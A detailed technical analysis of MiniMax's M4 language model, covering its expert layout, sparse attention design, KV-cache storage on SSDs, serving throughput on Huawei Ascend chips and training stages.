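MiniMax may also have held the model back until it could compete, though this is a guess with no direct evidence. K3 had raised the standard for very large open-weight models in July, and after M3 the company had strong reason to avoid another launch that a rival would surpass within two weeks. 证券时报 (Securities Times)'s *直击MiniMax伙伴日* reported that MiniMax gave M4 a mark of only 50 internally, so the company did not wait until it was fully satisfied with the model.

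Rebuilding its tools, a shortage of chips and a longer final stage of training could easily all have contributed to MiniMax's delay. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 64 days each one caused.

### The launch and the share price

The shares kept falling after October. In late November, Apple removed one of MiniMax's chat apps from its store over sexual content, according to a headline in Caixin. By 2 December the share price was about HK$111, a third below the listing price.

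The recovery started before MiniMax announced M4. Yicai reported that the shares rose more than 19% on 3 December, to HK$132.6, and MiniMax launched the model that evening, after the market had closed. Investors may have expected the launch or heard about it beforehand, but the reports do not establish why they bought.

The shares rose as much as 48% on 4 December while the wider market was falling. By late morning the gain had shrunk to a little over 34%, according to 中国基金报. That implies a price of about HK$178, 60% higher than two days earlier and just above the listing price, but still 87% below the March peak.

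Two days later, at the partner event, Yan suggested that M4 might be the best model in China and acknowledged users' complaint that it was too expensive. In China, M4 costs 5 yuan per million input tokens and 20 yuan per million output tokens, five times as much as M3.1 Flash. Yan's answer was a new harness, the software that manages a model's instructions and tools while it works on a task. Yan said it will reduce the cost of running frontier models and that MiniMax will soon make it open source.

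## How is M4 built?

At launch, MiniMax's GitHub page for M4 held a technical report, *Scaling Model Intelligence Under Compute Constraints*, and a notice that the weights would follow. *MiniMax M4 출시*, which summarizes the report, points out that nobody outside MiniMax can reproduce the report's design figures until the weights are released. Readers can still check some of the figures by arithmetic, because the parameter counts calculated from the layer dimensions have to match the total and active counts that MiniMax announced.

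M4's experts follow the same pattern as M3's, but on a larger scale. The attention has changed more, and is MiniMax's fourth attention design in under two years.

### Layers and experts

M4 has 68 layers, and each token passes through them as a list of 7,168 numbers, up from 3,072 in M2. The first four layers are dense. Each of the other 64 has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, and a text token uses four of the routed ones.

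M4 also takes images and video. A separate network, MiniMax ViT, first turns them into lists of numbers. A ViT, or vision transformer, cuts a picture into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The lists of numbers then go through the same 68 layers as the text, so M4 can relate a sentence to part of a picture with the same attention it uses to relate two sentences.

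M3 had a similar layout. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, each MoE layer in M3 had 128 routed experts and one shared expert, and each token used four of the routed experts. M3's first three layers were dense.

### Rebuilding the parameter count

The published dimensions leave out one number that matters a great deal, the inner width of an expert. If M4's experts have the same three-grid design as Kimi K3's, each grid measures 7,168 by that width. The width follows from the parameter counts:

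1. M4 has 2,740 billion parameters and uses 66 billion for a token, so it leaves 2,674 billion unused.
2. Nearly all of these belong to the experts that the router skips. It skips 380 in each of 64 layers, or 24,320 in all, which makes about 110 million parameters per expert.
3. Dividing by the size of the three grids gives the width:

$$\frac{2.674 \times 10^{12}}{24{,}320 \times 3 \times 7168} \approx 5113$$

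Rounding in the two announced counts allows any width from about 5,100 to 5,125. Developers normally choose multiples of 64 or more, which chips handle efficiently, and the only one in that range is 5,120. That figure is an inference, but the whole model then adds up well, if the shared experts are the same size as the routed ones:

| Part of M4 | Total parameters | Active for a text token |
|---|---|---|
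| Routed experts | 2,706 billion | 28 billion |
| Shared experts | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Attention, dense layers, vocabulary and the rest | about 31 billion | about 31 billion |
| Sum | about 2,744 billion | 66 billion |

Almost 99% of M4 is therefore routed experts, and yet they supply less than half of the parameters that a token uses.

The same subtraction for M3 gives about 57 million parameters per expert. M4 has 3.4 times as many routed experts as M3 (24,576 versus 7,296), and each is nearly twice as large. These two changes account for almost all the growth in total parameters.

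M4's experts are large and few for a model of its size. K3's experts are less than a third as large, and each token uses 16 of them in a layer. In MiniMax's own small-scale experiment for M2, many small experts did better than a few large ones, at least in mathematics and coding. M4's router can choose among about 890 million sets of four experts in a layer, compared with about 410 trillion sets of eight in M2.

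A plausible reason for using fewer, larger experts per token is hardware. When an MoE model runs on many chips, each token's list of numbers has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and sending it to four experts creates less traffic than sending it to eight or 16. Larger experts also give each chip bigger multiplications, which it performs more efficiently. M3 already used four experts per token.

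### Lightning attention in Text-01 and M1

MiniMax's first answer to the cost of attention on long texts, in Text-01 and M1, was a form of linear attention. The softmax in ordinary attention applies an exponential to each product of a query and a key, so the model has to compute every product separately. Without the exponential, the sum can be rearranged:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i = q_t S_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t$$

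*S<sub>t</sub>* is a grid of numbers that sums up the whole text so far. For each new token, the model adds one term to the grid and multiplies the query by the result, so the ten-thousandth token takes no more computation than the tenth. When keys and values have 128 numbers each, the grid holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is.

In linear attention, each grid depends on the one before, so a chip that could process thousands of tokens at once has to take them in order. Lightning attention gets around this by cutting the text into blocks. It compares all the tokens within a block with each other at once, and uses the grid only to bring in what came before the block.

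The other problem is harder to fix, because a grid of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a text that keeps growing. The model may struggle to recover one exact number from 200 pages back. A summary of the *MiniMax-01* paper, which introduced Text-01, describes a compromise in which most layers use lightning attention and ordinary attention returns at regular intervals. In Text-01, every eighth layer uses ordinary attention.

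M1 kept this hybrid. MiniMax reported that M1 needed 25% as much arithmetic as DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. The reduction came from attention, since M1 has more active parameters than R1 (45.9 billion against 37 billion).

### M2's return to full attention

Four months later MiniMax gave up the hybrid. M2 used ordinary attention, also called full attention, in every layer.

In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka highlights the experiments behind the decision. MiniMax compared full attention with a version that used sliding-window attention, which covers only a fixed distance back. In common-word extraction, one of the RULER long-context tests, the model has to name the most frequent words in a long list. At 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the sliding-window version scored 72. Full attention also led by 15 and 17.6 points on two translation tests.

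The losing design used a sliding window, not lightning attention, so these large gaps are not evidence against lightning attention. Word counting is also close to the worst case for a sliding window, because the evidence is spread over the whole text and most of it lies outside the window. The experiments do show that it is risky to limit a model's attention by distance alone. They do not settle whether a model can safely skip tokens based on their content, as M3 and M4 do.

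MiniMax's other reasons were about engineering. LMSYS (2025), from the group behind the SGLang software for running models, sets out several of them:

- Many linear designs spend their time moving data rather than calculating, even during training, so the theoretical saving in arithmetic doesn't turn into speed.
- Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding. Developers like to store caches at low precision to save memory, and small errors in a running grid carry forward into everything that follows.
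- Prefix caching is harder. When two requests begin with the same text, software can normally reuse the stored keys and values up to the point where the requests differ. A running grid has no separate entry for each token, so the software must save copies of it at the right places in advance.

VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* gives two more reasons for using full attention. The efficient designs worked poorly with speculative decoding, in which a small module drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. MiniMax also considered full attention necessary for multi-hop reasoning, where the answer depends on combining facts from different parts of the text.

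Raschka notes that prefix caching matters most for coding agents, because many attempts at a task start from the same repository and tool history. He thinks the engineering objections reflect limits of existing software, not of efficient attention itself.

### How M3 chose blocks

MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), which M3 introduced, avoids most of these objections because it keeps every key and value and reduces only how many the model reads for each token. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that M3 uses MSA in 57 of its 60 layers.

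Each attention layer does its work several times in parallel with different queries, and engineers call each of these parallel runs a head. In M3, several query heads form a group that shares one key and one value per token. Lai and colleagues add two branches to this arrangement:

1. The index branch computes one small extra query for each group of heads, and one small extra key for each token. It compares the query with the keys of all the earlier tokens.
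2. It combines the scores of neighbouring tokens into one score per block of 128 tokens, and keeps the best 16 blocks for each group.
3. The main branch performs ordinary softmax attention, but only on the tokens in those blocks, which number 2,048 at most.

The index still looks at the whole text, but it does so with far less arithmetic per token than the main heads would need.

Ordinary training can't work out how a slightly different index score would have changed the model's output, because a block is either selected or left out. According to the survey, MiniMax instead trains the index to imitate the main branch by giving high scores to the tokens on which the heads in its group, on average, put the most weight. Training begins with a period of full attention, which gives the index a complete pattern to imitate. After that, the index learns only from the tokens in the blocks it has selected.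 If it leaves out an important block, the main branch never reads that block, so this training signal can't reveal the mistake.

MiniMax also changed the order in which the software reads the cache. The software goes through the blocks one at a time and gathers all the queries that chose each one, so it reads each block only once instead of fetching 16 blocks for every query. MiniMax reported that this ran more than four times as fast as two open-source alternatives. It claimed that M3 as a whole needs one-twentieth of M2's computation per token at a context of a million tokens, with speed-ups of 9 times for prefill, when the model reads the prompt, and 15 times for decoding, when it writes the answer token by token.

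MSA did not solve the memory problem. *Twindex* (2026), a paper on serving sparse-attention models, explains that the software has to keep every past key and value because any of them may be needed later. The software also has to keep the index keys, which form a second cache.

### MSA2 step by step

M4 uses the second version, MSA2, in all 68 layers, so no layer has full attention. To process a token in a given layer, the model does the following:

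1. Two layers earlier, the index branch computes 16 index queries of 128 numbers each.
2. It compares them with the index keys of the earlier text. MSA2 merges every four consecutive index keys into one, using weights that it learned in training, so a million tokens leave 250,000 keys to compare.
3. It scores the text in blocks of 16 tokens and keeps 128 blocks. At a million tokens there are 62,500 blocks to choose from.
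4. When the token reaches the layer itself, the main branch runs softmax attention over the chosen blocks, again up to 2,048 tokens. It uses their original keys and values, not merged ones.

For query head *h* and token *i*, the last step is

$$o_{h,i} = \sum_{j \in S_i} \operatorname{softmax}_{j \in S_i}\!\left(\frac{q_{h,i} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) v_j, \qquad S_i = \Big\{\, j \le i : j \in \bigcup_{b \in A_i} B_b \,\Big\}$$

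*A<sub>i</sub>* is the set of chosen blocks, *B<sub>b</sub>* is the set of tokens in block *b*, and *d<sub>h</sub>* is the length of a key. *S<sub>i</sub>* is the set of all tokens in the chosen blocks, excluding any that come after token *i*. The formula is ordinary attention with *S<sub>i</sub>* in place of the whole text. If the text is shorter than 2,048 tokens, the selection includes all of it.

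Choosing blocks two layers ahead gives the system time to fetch them while it computes the layers in between, though it does not reduce the arithmetic. The extra time matters because MiniMax keeps most of M4's KV cache on solid-state drives.

MSA2's largest saving comes from storing one vector of 256 numbers per token that all 128 query heads share for both keys and values. Models of this kind mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its key by an angle that depends on the position. The value should not carry that rotation into the output, so a design that uses the full vector as the value has to rotate the result back, and at low precision the rotations add rounding errors. MSA2 instead rotates only 64 of the numbers and uses the other 192 as the value.

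*中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, an account of the technical report by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, gives the same dimensions as the Korean summary. The table compares the two versions. The figure of 1,024 stored numbers for M3 is inferred from MiniMax's statement that MSA2 cut the cache per token to a quarter.

| | MSA in M3 | MSA2 in M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that use it | 57 of 60 | 68 of 68 |
| Block size | 128 tokens | 16 tokens |
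| Blocks chosen | 16 for each group of heads | 128 for all heads together |
| Tokens read by each head | up to 2,048 | up to 2,048 |
| Numbers stored per token in a layer, without the index | 1,024 | 256 |
| Index keys | one per token | one per four tokens |
| Blocks chosen in | the same layer | the layer two before |

Smaller blocks let the model spread its 2,048 tokens over more places. Suppose a coding agent needs the definitions of 40 functions scattered across a large program. In one layer, a group of heads could reach at most 16 separate places in M3, but can reach 128 in M4. Most of each 128-token block in M3 might also be irrelevant code.

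But M4 also gave up M3's separate block selection for each group of heads. M3's 1,024 stored numbers would fit four groups, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers. If M3 had four groups, one layer could read up to 8,192 different tokens, whereas M4's heads all read the same 2,048. This brings MSA2 closer to DeepSeek's sparse attention, which also makes one selection for all heads. The survey lists MSA's separate selections as a main difference between MSA and DeepSeek's design.

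The heads also account for many of M4's active parameters. Computing 128 queries of 256 numbers each from a list of 7,168 numbers takes a grid of 235 million parameters, and turning 128 outputs of 192 numbers each back into a list of 7,168 takes another 176 million. With the smaller grids for keys and the index, attention would have about 428 million parameters per layer, or 29 billion in the model. That is 1% of all parameters but 44% of the active ones. The estimate may be slightly high, because it leaves less than 2 billion active parameters for the four dense layers and the vocabulary. MiniMax may store some of the grids in a more compact form.

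### The size of the KV cache

At 8 bits per number, each token adds 256 bytes to the cache in every layer. For the whole model, that is

$$256 \times 68 = 17{,}408 \text{ bytes per token}$$

or about 17 kilobytes. A context of a million tokens takes 17.4 gigabytes. If M4 stored as much per token and layer as M3 does, the same context would take about 70 gigabytes. A dense model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B would need about 164 gigabytes at the same precision, although it has less than 3% of M4's parameters.

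In addition to the main cache, M4 stores an index key of 128 numbers for every four tokens, which averages 32 numbers per token in each layer. If these numbers also take 8 bits each, the index adds about 2.2 gigabytes at a million tokens, an eighth of the size of the main cache. If M4 stored a key for every token, the index would add 8.7 gigabytes.

M4's index is not especially small, despite the merging, because other developers have shrunk theirs by putting it in fewer layers. The sizes in *Twindex* imply that the index of Zhipu's GLM takes about 2.8 gigabytes per million tokens, with a key for every token but in only 21 layers. The index of Alibaba's Qwen takes about 0.4 gigabytes, because it merges keys in fours, as M4 does, and keeps them in only 12 layers.

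For a service with many users, the fourfold cut in the main cache matters more. At four bits per parameter, M4's weights take up about 1,370 gigabytes. With caches of the old size, 20 users with full contexts would need that much memory again. With MSA2, the same amount of memory can hold the caches of nearly 80 such users.

### Kernel speed-ups

MiniMax compared the speed of MSA2's attention kernel, the program that computes attention on a chip, with that of MSA's. With 8-bit numbers, MSA2's kernel was 4.48 times as fast in prefill and 8 times as fast in decoding. In training, with 16-bit numbers, it was 3.98 times as fast in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and 1.54 times as fast in the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. The equivalent kernel for DeepSeek's V4-Pro ran at 3.26 times the speed of MSA's in prefill, 6.3 times in decoding, 3.57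 times in the forward pass and 0.96 times in the backward pass.

In its launch post, MiniMax presents the two largest figures as increases in prefill and decoding "throughput". Although that wording could easily suggest otherwise, M4 as a whole does not run eight times as fast, for three reasons.

The speeds are measured in operations per second, not tokens per second. MiniMax tested each design with its own number and size of heads, so the kernels did different amounts of work. If MSA2 needs twice as many operations per token as MSA, a kernel that performs eight times as many operations per second processes only four times as many tokens per second.

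MSA2 raises this rate partly by having the chip perform more operations on each byte. During decoding, a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Each 256-byte vector in M4's cache is used in 114,688 operations across the 128 heads, or 448 per byte. If every head had its own key and value, there would be about two operations per byte. MSA2 keeps the chip far busier, but part of the extra work is needed only because the model has so many large heads.

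The measurement also excludes the index, because MiniMax timed only the main attention. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) divides the time that MSA takes into four stages: computing the index queries and keys, scanning the index, picking the top blocks, and the main attention. The main attention's work per token stops growing once the context passes 2,048 tokens, but the index scan's keeps growing because each new token has to scan all the earlier index keys. Doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the total work of the scan.

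M4's dimensions show how much this matters. The table estimates the operations for one new token, in billions:

| Context so far | Using the active parameters | Index scan | Main attention | Full attention with the same heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 132 | 9 | 16 | 998 |
| 1 million tokens | 132 | 70 | 16 | 7,799 |

The index scan takes more compute than the main attention beyond about 230,000 tokens, and more than four times as much at a million. Even so, the two together use about a ninetieth of the compute that full attention would need. With heads like these, a million-token context would be impractical without some form of sparse attention.

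The third reason, also shown in the table, is that most of M4's arithmetic happens outside attention, in the experts and the other grids of parameters, which a faster attention kernel does not speed up. If the main attention took a fifth of the time needed to write a token, making it eight times as fast would cut the total by 17.5%, so the model would write about 1.2 times as fast. If attention took half the time, the model would write about 1.8 times as fast.

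### What sparse selection can miss

In each layer, a token outside the chosen blocks has no direct influence on the current token. M4 reads at most 1.6% of a 128,000-token context in a layer, and at most 0.2% of a million-token context. That is enough to find a clause in a contract, but it may not be enough for questions whose evidence is spread throughout the text, such as which words occur most often or whether a long program ever breaks a rule.

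The limit is less severe than those percentages suggest. Layers can select different blocks, and 68 layers with no overlap would together read about 139,000 tokens, or 14% of a million. The model also selects blocks again for every token it writes. By the later layers, each token it reads already carries information from the earlier text that token drew on, so a sentence the model skips now may still reach it through a later one.

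Two of MSA2's efficiency measures could make block selection worse. Merging four index keys into one may obscure a rare but important token, such as a variable name, among ordinary ones. Choosing blocks two layers ahead means the index uses an earlier state of the token. If the model determines what it needs to look up only in the layer just before the lookup, that information comes too late to affect the choice. Neither problem is necessarily serious, because training can teach the model to prepare its lookups earlier, but only quality tests can show whether they are.

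According to The Context's article on M3, MiniMax trained comparison models with and without MSA and reported that MSA matched full attention on the vast majority of capabilities. This implies some exceptions, which would be the most useful results for judging what a model loses through selection.

MiniMax's launch post introduces MSA2 and gives memory and speed figures, but does not compare its quality with that of full attention. M4's benchmark scores cannot provide that comparison because they also reflect the model's size, data and training. The word-extraction test that gave evidence against sliding windows in M2 would be worth repeating because it requires information from the whole text.

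A more common test is to hide one fact, the "needle", in a long text and have the model find it. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) suggests that such tests are a poor measure of the rest of the selection. The researchers replaced the index keys of a small Qwen model with approximations predicted from another model's cache. At 64,000 tokens, the altered index picked only 63% of the blocks the original would have picked. Yet it almost always kept the block with the needle, and the model's answers matched the unaltered model's on 91 of 92 items.

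The 37% of blocks that changed may have been unimportant, or they may have mattered for something that a needle test doesn't measure. The experiment used one pair of models and one training run, and the Qwen model has linear attention in three-quarters of its layers, so its results don't show how M4 would behave. They do mean that a high needle score for M4 alone would not show that MSA2 is as good as full attention.

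## How does M4 run on chips with little fast memory?

MSA2 shrinks the KV cache, but a host has to fit M4's weights into HBM before it can serve users. The weights take up 2,740 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and 1,370 at 4 bits. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, one of the Chinese chips MiniMax runs M4 on, has 144 gigabytes of HBM, half as much as Nvidia's GB300. Export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to buy chips with more HBM. MiniMax therefore moves most of the KV cache to SSDs and keeps the HBM mainly for the weights.

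### How many chips the weights need

Dividing the size of the weights by the HBM of one chip, and rounding up, gives the smallest number of chips that could hold M4:

| Chip | HBM per chip | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 39 | 20 | 10 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 39 | 20 | 10 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 288 GB | 20 | 10 | 5 |

The minimums in the last column are slightly too low because four-bit formats usually store a scaling factor for every 16 or 32 numbers. This adds 6% to 12% to the memory needed and raises each minimum by one chip. Servers tend to hold eight chips. Eight 950DTs have 1,152 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little for M4 even at 4 bits. Eight GB300s have 2,304 gigabytes, which is enough at 4 bits but not at 8.

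MiniMax does not appear to have said which precision it uses for M4's weights, and its earlier models offer mixed evidence. According to SemiAnalysis, M3's weights came in 16-bit and 8-bit versions. For M3.1 Flash, vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running models, added support for Nvidia's four-bit format on the day MiniMax published the weights. Four bits is a reasonable guess for M4's experts, which make up almost 99% of its parameters.

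Even when the weights fit in memory, memory bandwidth limits how fast the model runs. A chip serving many users at once has to read nearly all the weights it holds for each new token. The 950DT can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second, half as much as the GB300. If M4 were split across ten 950DTs at 4 bits per weight, each chip would hold 137 gigabytes and need 34 milliseconds to read them, so no user could get more than about 29 tokens per second.

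Spreading the model over more chips speeds it up. Suppose a host uses 64 950DTs at 4 bits:

1. Each chip holds six of the 384 routed experts in every MoE layer, which take 21 gigabytes.
2. It also holds its own copy of everything that all tokens share, another 19 gigabytes.
3. Reading those 40 gigabytes takes 10 milliseconds, which allows up to 100 tokens per second for each user.
4. About 104 gigabytes of HBM remain for users' caches.

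This example doesn't describe MiniMax's actual setup, and a system that drafts several tokens and checks them together could reach the same speed with fewer chips. But it shows why MiniMax runs M4 on "supernodes", large groups of chips joined by a network fast enough to let them work as one machine.

### Who could host M4

If MiniMax published the weights, cloud companies, specialised API hosts and institutions with their own AI clusters could run M4 at full speed. Hosts outside China might not have to wait long for the software, since vLLM supported M3.1 Flash on Nvidia and AMD chips from the first day. But M4 is much more demanding than its predecessors. Nvidia's instructions for M3 use eight chips, and vLLM's instructions for M3.1 Flash use four.

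快科技's *仅0.6%成本绕过HBM卡脖子 国产大模型MiniMax开源MFlashKV优化技术* (2026), a Chinese technology report, puts the price of HBM at $220 per gigabyte. At that price, the HBM needed to hold M4's weights would alone cost about $300,000 at 4 bits per weight or $600,000 at 8 bits.

A single user who accepts slow output could manage with much less. Ordinary server memory costs $10 to $34 per gigabyte, so enough to hold the four-bit weights would cost between $14,000 and $47,000. M4 uses 33 gigabytes of weights per token at that precision, so a server whose memory delivers 500 gigabytes a second could write at most 15 tokens per second for one user. Such a machine would suit a researcher studying M4, but not a company with customers. SemiAnalysis lists KTransformers, a program that splits a model between an AI chip and ordinary memory, among the ways to run M3.

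### Why the cache can leave HBM and the weights cannot

A token uses only four of the 384 routed experts in a layer, so it might seem that the others could wait on an SSD. That would work for one user, but not for hundreds. If the router spread its choices evenly, the share of a layer's experts that *n* tokens need between them would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{4}{384}\right)^n$$

With 100 users, the system needs 65% of the experts at every step, and with 500 it needs over 99%. It would have to fetch them from the drives again for every token.

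MSA2 reads only a small part of each user's KV cache in a layer, and the rest can stay where it is until the model selects a different part.

The cache also grows as agents work. *Mayfly* (2026), a paper on flash memory for AI agents, simulated recorded agent sessions on a single H200, using step times fitted to measurements on the real chip. When 32 sessions started together, their caches peaked at 236 to 252 gigabytes, far above the H200's 141 gigabytes of HBM. Much of an ordinary agent's cache sits idle while the user reads or types, so software has time to move it to slower storage. In *Mayfly*'s runs, however, a program started each agent's next turn as soon as a tool had finished, so the caches in immediate use alone exceeded the HBM.

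Other companies already store caches outside HBM. *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a commercial Alibaba Cloud service that keeps them in ordinary memory and cloud storage. The service cuts the wait for the first token of an answer by up to 80%, because the model doesn't have to reprocess a prompt it has already seen. MiniMax's system, MFlashKV, reads from SSDs while the model is writing the answer, which is harder because any delay then slows down every token.

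### MFlashKV step by step

MFlashKV keeps the complete cache on SSDs, either in the same machine or elsewhere on the network. According to *MiniMax M4 출시*, HBM holds only the compressed index of each active session, the blocks at the start of the text, the most recent blocks, and older blocks that the model reads often. For each new token, the system works through every layer like this:

1. The index branch chooses 128 blocks for a layer while the model is still two layers before it.
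2. MFlashKV checks which of those blocks are already in HBM and plans reads for the rest.
3. The AI chip itself sends the read requests to the SSDs. It does not wait for the answers, but goes on computing the layers in between.
4. When all the chosen blocks have arrived, the layer's attention step begins.

In most computers, the main processor handles requests to a drive. When each token needs thousands of small reads, sending every request through the main processor could take longer than the reads themselves, so MFlashKV lets the AI chip make the requests instead.

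The size of the blocks suits the drives. At 8 bits per number, a token takes up 256 bytes in each layer, so a block takes up

$$16 \text{ tokens} \times 256 \text{ bytes} = 4{,}096 \text{ bytes} = 4 \text{ KiB}$$

Each block is four kibibytes, the size of one SSD page and the smallest amount the system reads at a time, so one read fetches exactly one block. Blocks of eight tokens would waste half of every read, and with 16-bit numbers each block would need two pages.

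The saving in HBM is large. MiniMax's throughput figures imply about 16 users per chip. If each had a context of a million tokens, their caches would take up 279 gigabytes, almost twice the 950DT's HBM. The index for all 16 would take up only 35 gigabytes, which would fit in the 104 gigabytes left over in the 64-chip example, with room for the often-read blocks.

### How much the drives have to deliver

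If none of the chosen blocks were in HBM, every token would require 128 reads in each of 68 layers, or 8,704 reads totaling about 36 megabytes. At the 1,589 tokens per second that MiniMax reports for each 950DT, the drives would have to deliver 57 gigabytes per second to each chip, in almost 14 million reads. A drive that delivers 5 gigabytes per second could supply only 9% of this.

The often-read blocks in HBM must therefore supply most of the reads, unless each chip has many drives. It's plausible that they can, because a model writing one function in a program will probably look up the same definitions for many tokens in a row. The drives should be busiest when the model moves to a new part of its task and needs many blocks it hasn't read recently.

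At 100 tokens per second, with one token per pass, each of M4's layers takes about 147 microseconds, so choosing blocks two layers early gives the drives less than 0.3 milliseconds to return them. A flash drive typically needs around 0.1 milliseconds to return a page when it isn't busy.

MiniMax's launch post claims that loading adds no delay because it happens during the earlier layer's computation. If a block does arrive late, attention waits for it rather than skipping it or substituting another, so the delay should slow the answer but not change it. One slow drive may also hold up users whose own blocks arrived on time, because a chip processes many users' tokens together and the chips in a supernode depend on one another's experts.

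### What MiniMax measured, and what SSDs cost

MiniMax compared M4 with its cache on SSDs and with its cache entirely in HBM. 快科技 reports that the SSD version reached 99.3% of the HBM version's throughput, with a median of 14.2 milliseconds per token, but also that its output was 39% higher because of its greater capacity. Both results can be true if the first compares equal loads and the second compares the most that each version could handle. Using SSDs lets a chip take on more requests before its HBM is full, though it doesn't make any one request faster.

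A median of 14.2 milliseconds per token is about 70 tokens per second for each user, below the 100 MiniMax claims. The median also doesn't reflect the slowest tokens, which are the ones late reads would affect. The 99th percentile would be a better test of whether the drives keep up.

MiniMax puts the cost saving at 99.4%, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax开源MFlashKV* (2026). This figure compares prices per gigabyte. 快科技 gives $1.25 for SSDs, which is 1/176 of the price of HBM. A million-token cache takes up about $3,800 worth of HBM or $22 worth of SSD. The cost of serving M4 falls by much less than 99.4%, because the weights, the index and the often-read blocks stay in HBM.

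Flash memory also wears out as software writes to it. *Gandalf* (2026) addresses how to make drives last longer under this kind of use. At 1,589 tokens per second, M4's output alone adds about 2.4 terabytes of cache per chip each day. If users also sent ten new tokens of input for every token of output, the daily total would be 26 terabytes. Drives rated for one full rewrite a day would then need at least 26 terabytes of capacity per chip, or the host would have to replace them early.

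MiniMax published the code for MFlashKV's storage engine on 7 December, with support for the 950DT. Outsiders can now test how fast it reads blocks, but the number it has to read depends on which blocks M4 selects. MiniMax's test with the whole cache in HBM shows that M4 can run without MFlashKV, so a host with plenty of HBM could leave it out.

### The comparison with Nvidia's GB300

MiniMax's main claim about serving is that M4 writes 1,589 tokens per second on each Huawei 950DT when every user receives 100 tokens per second, which it says is three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. 中国宁波网's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026), which reprints an article from the state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph, specifies that 1,589 is the rate for decoding, when the model writes its answer. M4 also runs on supernodes of the Zhenwu M890, a chip from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, but the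 claim covers only the 950DT.

The speed per user matters because a host can trade it against total output. A chip that handles more users at once produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer. A chip therefore has a curve of possible results, and 100 tokens per second is one point on it.

| | MiniMax M4 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia GB300 |
| HBM per chip | 144 GB | 288 GB |
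| Active parameters | 66 billion | 104 billion |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,589 | about 530 |
| Share of the chip's peak arithmetic | about 10% | under 1% |
| Source of the throughput figure | MiniMax | SemiAnalysis |

MiniMax stresses that the 950DT has only 13% of the GB300's computing power. That matches the chips' peak rates for 4-bit numbers, which are 2 quadrillion operations a second for the 950DT and 15 quadrillion for the GB300. For 8-bit numbers, the share would be about 20%.

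The 950DT's slower arithmetic matters less for decoding. At two operations per active parameter, generating M4's 1,589 tokens a second takes about 0.2 quadrillion operations a second, not counting attention, and even the 950DT can do more than that. Memory limits decoding much more often, and the 950DT has half the GB300's memory capacity and bandwidth, compared with an eighth of its arithmetic speed. The GB300's advantage in arithmetic would matter more for reading long prompts and for training.

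The difference in active parameters doesn't explain the result either, since K3.1 does only about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token as M4. If bandwidth were the only limit, M4 would run about twice as fast on a GB300 as on a 950DT, and so six times as fast as K3.1 on the same chip. M4's smaller cache and MFlashKV may account for much of the remaining gap by letting each chip serve more users. Software could also account for some of it, because MiniMax tuned M4 for one chip but took the Kimi figure from a public benchmark that covers many models.

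MiniMax's lead also depends on the speed it chose. *MiniMax M4 출시* reports that above about 130 tokens per second per user, M4's curve on the 950DT falls below those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on the GB300. This is probably because each chip serves fewer users at higher speeds, so reading the weights takes up more of the time, and the GB300 reads them twice as fast. Faster output also leaves less time for the SSDs, since M4 spends only 113 microseconds on each layer at 130 tokens per second.

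It is also unclear which chips MiniMax counted. According to 东方财富网, MFlashKV works in systems where some machines read prompts and others write answers. If MiniMax divided the output only by the number of chips that write answers, the comparison is fair only if the GB300 figure also leaves out the chips that read prompts.

Press accounts treated a result about models as a result about chips. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) describes M4 on the 950DT as matching rival models on the GB300. 快科技 went further and wrote that the 950 itself could now compete with the GB300. That does not follow, because the model, the chip and the software all changed at once. But if the figures are accurate, a developer that designs a model around scarce HBM can serve 2.74 trillion parameters at a useful speed on chips with half the memory of Nvidia's.

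To compare the chips, someone would have to run the same model on both. K3.1's weights are public, so a company with enough 950DTs could already try running it on them. Running M4 on GB300s has to wait until M4's weights are released. Until then, API customers can measure how fast M4 answers them, but not its throughput per chip, because they can't see how many chips are serving them or how many other users share those chips.

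## How was M4 trained under limits on computing power?

MiniMax needs chips to train new models and test them, and also to serve the customers of its current ones. According to *MiniMax M4 출시*, M4's technical report starts from the problem that the company has to combine several kinds of AI chip, many with little HBM. MiniMax trained M4 in four stages:

1. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in a huge body of data.
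2. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learned to imitate example answers.
3. MiniMax took the SFT model as a common starting point and trained 28 specialists from it by reinforcement learning.
4. It then trained one general model to match the specialists.

MiniMax began work on the design about a year before the launch, according to iFeng's report of Yan Junjie's talk on 6 December. Over that year it rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure, including its computing clusters, storage, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments where agents can practise and run code without affecting anything outside.

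### How much computing power did M4 take?

MiniMax has published proportions of computing power, not amounts. M4's RL used 20% as much computing power as its pretraining. According to MiniMax's launch post, RL and evaluation together account for 30–40% of all the computing power used for research and development.

The RL run alone can't account for the second figure. If MiniMax had only pretrained M4 and run RL on it, RL would be a sixth of the total compute. To reach 30–40%, evaluation and trial runs of RL must have used at least another 23–47% of the pretraining amount, more than the main RL run used.

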